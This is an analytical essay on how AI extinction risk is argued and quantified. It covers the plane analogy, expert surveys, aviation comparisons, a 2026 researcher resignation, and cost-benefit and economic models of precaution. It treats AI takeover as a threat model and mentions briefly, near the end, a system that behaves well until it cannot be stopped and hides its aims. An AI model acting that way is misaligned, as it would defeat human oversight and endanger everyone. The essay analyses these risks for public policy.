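Harris and Raskin used the plane comparison to introduce their talk, and it is now better remembered than most of what followed. Although they called a takeover by self-improving AI a real concern, extinction was not their main subject. They said they had come to discuss other things, such as scams that use cloned voices.

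### Where the 10% came from

The statistic comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), conducted the previous summer. Some respondents estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, so at least half of them gave 10% or more. The survey had 738 respondents, but Grace and colleagues report that only 162 answered this question, so "half of AI researchers" refers to about 80 people.

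The 162 people represent all 738 tolerably well, because AI Impacts chose at random who would see which question. The margin of error is about eight percentage points for a share near one half. A separate and larger problem is that the 738 may not resemble the researchers who never replied.

The choice of question matters more than the number of answers. Harris and Raskin used the question with the higher median. Another 149 respondents, asked about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, gave a median of 5%. On the survey's general question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, 48% of 559 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, so "nearly half" would have fairly summarized a much larger set of answers. Harris and Raskin did not mention in the talk that a quarter of respondents gave that outcome no chance.

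Harris and Raskin also simplified the outcome by speaking of extinction, when the question also covered a future in which people survive but are disempowered. The question set no deadline either, whereas a plane crash would happen within hours of takeoff.

The 2023 survey supported their claim better. This time 661 people answered the question about losing control, and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more. The share was lower on the survey's other three questions, ranging from 38% to 47%. It would be accurate to say that between about two-fifths and a half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question.

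AI Impacts has also released the results of its 2024 survey. The blogger Scott Alexander cites them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), an essay on the motives behind warnings about AI. He reports that more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Harris and Raskin had little support for their claim about half of AI researchers when they made it, but two larger surveys have since found much the same thing.

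Their description of the respondents as the engineers who built the plane is still inaccurate. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at leading conferences, and Alexander notes that most of those in the 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation. The respondents are more like aerodynamics researchers, many of whom have never worked on this plane.

### What the comparison gets right

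A passenger can sensibly refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, whether they consider only their own life or those of the perhaps 300 people in the cabin. This reasoning is not Pascalian, because it doesn't depend on septillions of future descendants. The comparison is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks that a 10% risk is too small to act on.

The comparison also works at much lower probabilities. Few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, or even a 0.38% chance, which is one crash in 263 flights and the probability that superforecasters gave for extinction by 2100. At one in a million, most people probably would board, since they accept that much risk on a long bicycle ride. A sceptic who thinks 10% is ten or a hundred times too high should still be reluctant to board.

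A flight lasts a few hours, whereas a 10% risk from AI might be spread over a century, but this difference does little to weaken the comparison. At the current risk of about one death per 30 million passenger journeys, someone who flew every day for a hundred years would have roughly a one in 800 chance of dying in a crash. A 10% risk from AI over the same period is about 80 times higher.

### Crash records and disagreement among the engineers

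If aircraft engineers said a plane had a 10% chance of crashing, passengers would assume the engineers had tested the parts and studied earlier crashes. AI researchers had nothing comparable to study, and the typical respondent in 2023 spent 16 minutes on the entire survey. The comparison makes their estimates seem better founded than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint, that such estimates are feelings dressed up as numbers.

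The best reply is that a plane without a track record is untested, and regulators do not let airlines sell tickets for untested planes. Passengers would not be reassured if the engineers said they had no idea how likely a crash was. This reply is good, but it assumes that AI belongs with aircraft rather than with products like spreadsheets, which companies release without proving that they won't kill anyone. The reason to group AI with aircraft is an argument that it could kill people, such as Carlsmith's. Anyone who rejects such arguments has no reason to accept the comparison.

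A listener may also picture engineers who agree that the plane has a fault. Harris and Raskin did say "half", but listeners can easily forget the other half of the researchers, some of whom thought the risk was zero. Engineers who disagreed this much about a real plane could take it apart to check, whereas forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued about AI for months and barely changed their estimates.

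Passengers could refuse to fly even if the engineers disagreed, though. If half of the engineers said 10% and the rest said zero, the average would be 5%, and almost nobody would fly at that risk. That average assumes that both halves are equally credible. If the worried engineers had never seen the engines and the others had designed them, passengers could reasonably give the worried ones less weight. With AI, it is not obvious which side understands the systems better, since many of the people who built the current ones are among the most worried.

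### What waits at the destination

A passenger who refuses to board loses very little. There will be another flight, and the trip was probably a holiday or a meeting. But AI might cure diseases and make most people much richer, and 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. In a fairer comparison, the plane would be carrying patients to the only hospital that can treat them. Someone who would otherwise die within the year might sensibly accept a 10% chance of a crash, just as patients accept dangerous operations.

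But the hospital will still be there next week, so the airline could repair the plane first, though some patients would die while they waited. About 60 million people die each year, so some 600 million would die during a ten-year delay to advanced AI. If the delay cut the chance of everyone dying from 5% to 0.5%, it would save 360 million of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation. The delay would be worthwhile on this count unless AI could have prevented more than 60% of all deaths during those ten years, starting immediately.

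That is a very optimistic view of AI, so the reply is strong if a delay would cut the risk by nine-tenths. But if waiting ten years cut the risk only from 5% to 4.5%, it would save 40 million lives, and AI that prevented just 7% of deaths during those years would save more. So people who disagree about how good AI will be often disagree just as much about what researchers could accomplish with extra time.

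### Passengers who cannot get off

The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because a nervous flyer can decide not to board, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to take it, including children, people who have never used a computer and people in countries with no AI industry.

A defender of AI development could answer that governments constantly accept risks on behalf of people who haven't agreed to them. Planes fly over houses, and the residents can't opt out. This is acceptable because the risk to the residents is tiny, they share in the benefits of air travel, and they can vote for politicians who would restrict flights. This argument supports letting a government decide about AI much more than it supports letting a company decide alone.

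The same fact also makes refusal less useful. A passenger who walks away avoids the whole 10% risk and loses only the price of a ticket. A company that stops developing AI still faces the risk because its competitors will carry on, and so does a country that bans development while others continue. Only a decision that binds all the leading developers resembles grounding the plane, and even then some might cheat. Harris and Raskin made this point themselves when they warned of a race that ends in tragedy if nobody coordinates. The passenger has a 10% chance of making a difference by refusing, and almost everyone who worries about AI has a far smaller one.

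### How much safer flying is

Real planes are very safe. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, gives the risk of death as one in 30 million per flight, with about 150 deaths a year. These figures are consistent if passengers make about 4.5 billion journeys a year, so one in 30 million is the risk to one passenger on one flight. The chance that a given flight has a fatal accident is higher, because many fatal accidents leave survivors. Airlines operate roughly 40 million flights a year and usually have a handful of fatal accidents, so that chance is about one in five to ten million.

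A 10% chance of dying is three million times the ordinary risk to a passenger. If every flight carried a 10% risk of crashing, about 11,000 planes would crash each day.

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He writes that expert forecasters consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation, and that AI experts consider it 30,000 times riskier. He compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

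The article doesn't show how he reached these ratios, but the Dreamliners give a clue. If each carries about 330 people, five crashes a day would kill some 600,000 people a year, which is 4,000 times 150. So Noetel seems to be comparing expected deaths per year, not the risk of a flight with the risk of using a chatbot. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament come close to reproducing both of his figures. In this reconstruction, extinction kills eight billion people, any lesser global catastrophe kills a tenth of that number, and the expected deaths are spread evenly over the 75 years to 2100:

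| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 30 million | 240 million |
| Chance of a lesser global catastrophe | 1.6% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from a lesser catastrophe | 13 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 580,000 | 4.2 million |
| Ratio to 150 aviation deaths | 3,900 | 28,000 |

If this is how Noetel did the calculation, his arithmetic is sound. But he is wrong to write that Australians "currently" face this level of risk, because the superforecasters thought that nearly all of the danger lay decades ahead. Their forecasts for the period up to 2030 imply only about 11,000 expected deaths a year, roughly 70 times the number in aviation. The AI experts' forecasts for the same period imply about 3,500 times the aviation number.

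The Dreamliner comparison is also misleading because five crashes a day would cause a steady, visible stream of deaths and prompt an immediate public inquiry. Superforecasters think by far the most likely outcome is that AI causes no global catastrophe. The 580,000 deaths are an average over that outcome and a few terrible ones. Averages of this kind are legitimate, and insurers use them for earthquakes.

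The accuracy of the forecasts matters much more than either of these points. Noetel describes the forecasters as people with proven records in prediction tournaments, but the superforecasters earned theirs on short-range questions, and the AI experts had no comparable records. The exact ratio therefore deserves little confidence. We can be much more confident that the risk from AI exceeds aviation's, because that would be true even if the ratio were a thousand times too high. For AI to be as safe as flying by this measure, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be below about one in 700,000, even if AI posed no danger short of extinction. Someone who believes the chance is that low is close to saying that only a Pascalian argument could justify concern.

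It is less clear that Australians would insist on aviation's standard if they had to give something up for it, since the question of whether AI should be as safe as flying includes no trade-off. Noetel's other survey questions are more informative because they include one. Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

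If the other half would accept that bargain, then at least 44% of the sample both expect AI to be as safe as flying and would take a far larger risk for a big enough reward. These views may be consistent, since people can want airline safety from a product that writes emails and accept more danger from one that gives them 20 more years of life. Even so, the 94% figure is better evidence that Australians dislike risk from AI than that they have a particular limit in mind. Only 23% of them trust technology companies to keep AI safe, which may explain much of the answer.

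### Boeing's head of safety

The comparison reappeared in a new form in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, posted on X that he was resigning. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI for a total of three years. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his accusation that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He said his colleagues could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

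Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right and that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making sure that superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, does what people intend. Another employee, Samuel Marks, confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, according to Fortune (2026).

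Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

This version improves on Harris and Raskin's in several ways. The speaker works for the manufacturer and knows the product, whereas most of the 162 survey respondents probably did not. The danger lies in the next generation of aircraft, which matches Hubinger's fear of superintelligence rather than of the models people use today. So a sensible listener would not need to leave the plane they are sitting in, but would want somebody to stop Boeing from building the next one until it had a solution.

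The new version, however, replaces a survey with one person's view. Stanciuc calls Hubinger's figure a personal estimate, and it is more extreme than the survey answers because it covers only ten years and only deaths. By Noetel's method, a 10% chance of everyone dying within a decade comes to more than 500,000 times annual aviation deaths. Axios warns that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A real head of safety would have to use test results to explain the figure to a regulator before anyone acted on it or dismissed it.

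Coxon gave little explanation either, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) faults him for this, though it also suggests that a vague warning may make it easier for other researchers to speak up without having to prove their claims. He is like an engineer who resigns because the plane is unsafe but doesn't name the faulty part. Passengers would be right to worry and to want to know which part it was.

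Anthropic responded that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. Such tests may make current models safer, but they do not address Hubinger's point that nobody at the company yet knows how to control the systems it expects to build later.

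### Whether the warning is a sales pitch

Some readers saw the episode as marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. On this view, the warnings also distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also argues that such warnings can advertise the technology's extraordinary power.

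This charge is more plausible than the plane comparison first makes it seem, because AI companies sell capability. An investor who hears that a product is "powerful enough to destroy humanity" might conclude that it is powerful enough to replace an accounting department. An airline sells safety, so it has no such reason to announce that its aircraft might kill everyone, and none has ever tried to fill seats that way.

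The charge fits Coxon badly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he has nothing to gain from a higher share price. The charge also doesn't fit the warning's likely effect on the share sale very well. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* describes the warning as a potential complication for the sale, and investors do not usually welcome news that a company's own safety staff expect its industry to end in disaster.

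In a broader reply, Alexander points out that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned, and that the heads of those companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that marketing did not create the concern. Companies may still benefit from repeating the warnings, because people can profit from a warning they sincerely believe.

Hubinger's motives are weaker evidence about the size of the probability than either side of the dispute seems to think. If his estimate were only a sales pitch, a government could ignore it and still have the surveys of academics. He is probably entirely sincere, but he could still be wrong. An engineer who gives up a fortune to warn passengers has shown that he believes the plane is dangerous, but somebody still needs to inspect it to find out whether he is right.

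### How audiences respond

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, though that count doesn't show how many viewers took it seriously. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why it spread when so many earlier warnings like it had not. Axios suggests that people outside the labs increasingly see such estimates as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment. According to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, AI researchers backed the warning but the Pentagon rejected it.

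A study from six months earlier measured opinions directly. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

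Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses answers from the 89 people who completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study reports as a rise from 50% to 70%.

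That overstates the change. The median person had only to move up one range for the reported figure to jump by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer at all. Of the rest, 29 went up and six went down. How far people moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
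|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The drop among experts comes from two people, so it means very little. It is more interesting that newcomers' estimates moved most, because newcomers and experts had given similar estimates beforehand. Newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or they may have had no counterarguments ready, and the study can't distinguish these explanations. Either would fit the result of Field's experiment, in which a short written warning barely changed experts' opinions.

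The audience was far from typical, since most people who attend an event for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already think the subject matters. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. About half of those present did not complete both surveys, and the ones who left early or ignored the second survey may have been the least impressed.

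The study also had no comparison group, such as people who attended a talk on another subject and answered the same questions. Some attendees may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. Soares and Kestin, who wrote the study, ran the event whose success they were measuring. They acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. The results are good evidence that an hour of argument can raise interested newcomers' estimates by about ten points, but they give no reason to think the higher estimates are more accurate.

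The attendees' average estimate was over 50%, yet they presumably went home and carried on as usual, while people who thought their plane had an even chance of crashing would panic. The attendees may not have fully meant the number, since they rated their confidence at only 2.7 out of 5 beforehand. But calm behaviour alone doesn't show that someone is insincere, because passengers who can't leave a plane or reach the cockpit might also sit quietly.

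Nobody seems to have tested the plane comparison in this way, though it would be easy. Researchers could tell one group only that half of the surveyed AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and give another group the same figure along with the plane comparison. They could then ask both groups which precautions they support and what they think the 10% is based on. If the second group supported more precautions but believed the figure came from something like crash records, the comparison would persuade people partly by misinforming them.

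## What each form of argument must show to justify precautions

Someone who would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing has agreed that 10% is too high a risk of death. They have not agreed that AI is that dangerous, or that any particular law would make it safer. The argument from a substantial probability has to establish both. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. The evidence supports a probability of about 1% or more that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within the lifetimes of people now alive.
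2. A particular precaution would lower that probability by an amount that people can roughly estimate.
3. By the standards governments apply to other dangers, a reduction of that size is worth the cost of the precaution.
4. Governments should therefore adopt the precaution.

A Pascalian argument for the same precaution has different premises:

1. The future could hold so many people that losing it would be vastly worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.
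2. The precaution has some chance, perhaps a minute one, of saving that future.
3. A rational government chooses whatever has the highest expected value, even when a minute probability decides the result.
4. Governments should therefore adopt the precaution.

The Pascalian argument needs hardly any evidence about AI, but it depends on a moral claim about people who don't exist yet and on a decision rule that many philosophers reject. Someone who argues from a substantial probability needs neither, but has to defend three claims about the world, any of which could be false.

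### Which objections matter to which argument

| Objection | Pascalian argument | Argument from a substantial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minute probabilities should not decide anything | Fatal | No effect |
| Nobody is worse off for never having existed | Fatal, if correct | No effect |
| The evidence does not support 5% | Little effect, since far less would do | Serious |
| The precaution probably won't work | Little effect, since a minute chance would do | Serious |
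| The precaution costs too much | Little effect | Serious |
| The precaution could make things worse | Serious | Serious |

Precautions could backfire, which is a problem for both the Pascalian argument and the argument from substantial probability. Suppose a law has two chances in a sextillion of saving the far future and three in a sextillion of ruining it. The Pascalian argument then implies that one should vote against the law, but nobody can estimate such small probabilities precisely enough to tell those two figures apart.

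In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue from a substantial probability. They write that if governments accepted a 10% chance of human extinction, that would be "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks", since regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere impose strict rules for dangers hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. This argument does not depend on septillions of future people existing, so critics would do better to dispute the 10% or ask whether the agreement would work.

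Advocates can also miss the point. Replying that they think the risk is 10% doesn't answer a critic who asks where that number came from, or who doubts that any law would reduce the risk. Some advocates also switch arguments, citing 10% when someone calls the risk a Pascalian bet, then counting everyone who might ever live when they calculate what a precaution is worth.

Doctorow's complaint about Bengio similarly addresses only an argument from the mere possibility of catastrophe. But Scher and colleagues quote Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome, and an argument based on that figure needs a different answer.

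### People who accept the Pascalian argument

In an article for Philosophy Now, Leben defends a Pascalian argument in which the destruction of humanity is an infinite loss, and any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit. He calls the premises "extremely credible". The chance must be plausible, which excludes fears such as the Large Hadron Collider creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. Once a danger passes that test, its probability no longer matters, so a 1% risk and a 90% risk lead to the same decision.

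Leben then uses the same reasoning against a ban on AI. Humanity might also die out because it failed to build a superintelligent AI that could have protected it from some other threat. If that is plausible too, both building AI and banning it risk an infinite loss. Leben cancels the two losses and compares only the finite benefits, such as an end to disease and poverty, which favour building AI.

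The cancellation works only if the losses are infinite. If they are equal but finite, the more probable one matters more, so a 5% chance of dying out because of AI would outweigh a 0.5% chance of dying out for lack of it. Leben also leaves out timing. A society that waits fifty years can still build the AI, and the natural threats that AI might protect it from, such as giant asteroids, are rare.

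Wilkinson defends long shots more carefully, as do Greaves and MacAskill, though they are more tentative. People who agree with them can keep the Pascalian argument even though a more ordinary one is available, because it still gives them a reason to act if the risk turns out to be far below 1%.

But a government that followed the Pascalian argument consistently would have to do much more than regulate AI. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that the argument "overshoots". They describe a government that cuts pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, and builds sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. Voters would soon remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, conclude that democracies can't base policy on this argument and should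 count the lives of their present citizens instead.

### What a lower risk is worth to people alive now

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*, and estimate it from what people pay for safety equipment or the extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012.

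The United States has about 340 million people. If a catastrophe would kill all of them, the value of making it less likely is 340 million × $14.2 million × the cut in probability:

| Cut in the probability | Value to Americans now alive |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $48 trillion |
| 0.1 percentage points | $4.8 trillion |
| One in a million | $4.8 billion |
| One in a billion | $4.8 million |
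| One in a trillion | $4,800 |
| One in a sextillion | Less than a thousandth of a cent |

Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would justify an enormous programme, and cutting it by one in a million would still justify a large laboratory. A cut of one in a trillion would justify spending only about the price of a laptop.

Shulman and Thornley use this method to assess ten years of American spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than the forecasting studies use. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) to calculate a total risk of 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. The average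 American would therefore have about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They project that the whole package would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, a deliberately low value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. On assumptions they consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

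The argument does not rely on benefits to future generations, and about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Its weakest point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible for the package as a whole, but the estimate rests on judgement.

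We also can't infer much about AI from the total, because at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest would go on preparing for pandemics, and they think those measures would pay for themselves by preventing another disease as damaging as Covid-19. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would be worth spending if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Someone who thinks AI has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a catastrophe within the decade should reject even the $10 billion, because eliminating that risk entirely would still fall short of the required reduction.

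Shulman and Thornley leave some room for concern about the distant future. If each American would willingly pay $5 a year to protect it, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild. One could fairly object that people don't need to believe in septillions of descendants to think that ending humanity is worse than the deaths alone. They may feel they owe something to earlier generations, or not want to be the last. A cost-benefit test is also more likely to persuade a civil servant than a voter. Still, a programme that passes one without counting these concerns could appeal to a much wider range of people.

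### How much risk is worth taking for faster growth

Some economists instead ask how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. After 40 years of such growth, people would be about 45 times richer. According to Stanford GSB, American income per person only doubled in the past 40 years.

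How much extinction risk is worth taking depends mostly on how much wellbeing people get from extra money. Under *logarithmic utility*, which economists describe as a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. Jones finds that a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking in that case. At a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Wellbeing then has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already close to it, so the model supports taking only very small risks.

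Jones also found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers ordinary death rates. Suppose a person expects to live another 40 years, and AI would either extend that to 80 or kill them at once. If every year counts equally, they should accept anything up to a 50% chance of death. Extra years lose their value more slowly than extra money does, so longer life is a better reason for taking the risk than greater wealth. But the calculation assumes that AI must be developed now or not at all. Houlden extended the model to allow a pause for safety research and growth without advanced AI, and found that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

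Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate thresholds for a planner who wants the best outcome for humanity. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever. If AI takes over and shares human goals, consumption grows by 30% a year, and if it doesn't, everyone dies immediately. The planner discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year. The largest chance of extinction worth accepting is then:

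| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% |
| 1.5 (their baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

At a risk aversion of 0.7, the planner's future wellbeing adds up to infinity if the AI is friendly. Any chance of a friendly AI then justifies any risk, which is Pascal's wager used as an argument for building AI.

Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that arrive later. In their baseline case, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the risk kept growing as people became richer, the planner would never choose the AI.

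The baseline threshold of 0.28% is lower than almost every estimate in the surveys and tournaments, including the superforecasters' 0.38%. If it were reliable, it would be a powerful argument against building such systems, but it depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. The thresholds in the table correspond to the average person consuming about 47,000 times what they need to survive. If the ratio were 100, which for an American would put bare survival at about $1.50 a day, the same formulas would give a threshold of about 6% at a risk aversion of 1.5. Someone who accepts the tournament experts' 3% estimate would then build the AI instead of refusing.

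Growiec and Prettner warn that one number in their model represents two different attitudes, toward gambles and toward consuming now or later, and that the results are extremely sensitive to it. The models favor taking a large risk only under a special assumption, either that extra wealth keeps improving people's lives substantially however rich they become or that AI will make them live far longer. The models don't provide a threshold that a regulator could use.

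### How much to spend on reducing it

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will develop AI anyway. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

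In Jones's baseline model, AI has a one-off 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of a percentage point. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The optimal share averaged 8.1% but was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

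These percentages look far too high given his own figures. Ten years of spending at 15.8% comes to about $134,000 per person, but a cut in risk of a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 draft of the model seems to count the cost of one year of spending but the benefit of ten. With the full cost included, the baseline assumptions would not justify any spending.

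This shows how much depends on what the money can achieve, though it doesn't undermine the comparison with Covid-19 or the $100,000 that people should be willing to pay to remove a 1% risk. On Jones's baseline, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States about $9 trillion, nearly twice the $4.8 trillion it is worth at the current value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley expect their package to achieve a cut of that size for less than $400 billion. Both cost estimates are guesses, and the gap between them matters more to a finance ministry than whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

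Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Even with logarithmic utility, they find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If consumption grew at 30% a year, it would return to its original level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less outlandish than it sounds. But the figure assumes that the risk is removed entirely, which nobody can guarantee. It shows that safety would be extremely valuable, but not whether another billion dollars of research would reduce the risk by much.

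### From a probability to a policy

Brennan thinks heavy regulation is justified when nobody can rule out extinction. Someone who agrees still has to choose between a licensing law, a treaty and a research programme, each of which has its own drawbacks and ways of failing.

Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk justifies a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China. Their agreement would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded about fourfold. Inspectors would monitor any group of more than 16 top-end chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), and members would also ban some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues admit that this would sacrifice useful technology, impose costs on industry, give up America's lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments, but they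 argue that racing ahead is worse.

They may be right, but the 10% estimate isn't enough to establish that. Suppose a treaty would cut a 5% risk to 2% if it held, but had an even chance of collapsing and leaving secret projects that raised the risk to 6%. The expected risk would be 4%. If a licensing law could bring the risk down to 4% with less disruption, it would be the better choice. To defend the treaty, its supporters would need evidence about inspections and how rival governments behave, which no survey of AI researchers can provide.

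Governments can also prepare for particular disasters without first agreeing on a p(doom). Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would force someone to write down what could happen, how likely it is and what it would cost. Insurance can compensate people only if they and the insurer survive the disaster, so the exercise would be less useful for extinction than for the smaller catastrophes that might come first.

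In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. They want a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems share human goals is only one part. They consider *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part and want it to become central. They also want serious reform of the institutions that organise knowledge, work and government, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study what slows AI's effects on society.

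This approach fits Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 view that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to base policy on it. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is worth having whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% or one in a billion, because ordinary cyberattacks and power cuts happen every year. Resilience could also make a catastrophe less likely. In Carlsmith's chain of steps, a trillion dollars of damage leads to humanity's permanent disempowerment only if people fail to contain it, and well-prepared institutions would be more likely to succeed.

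Resilience would help much less against a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it, since there would be no early damage to recover from and perhaps no survivors. How far a government should rely on resilience therefore depends on which kind of disaster it expects. Kapoor and colleagues include work on the goals of AI systems among their defences, but two of the three have argued against restricting AI development. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from systems that hide their aims would also want limits on building them.
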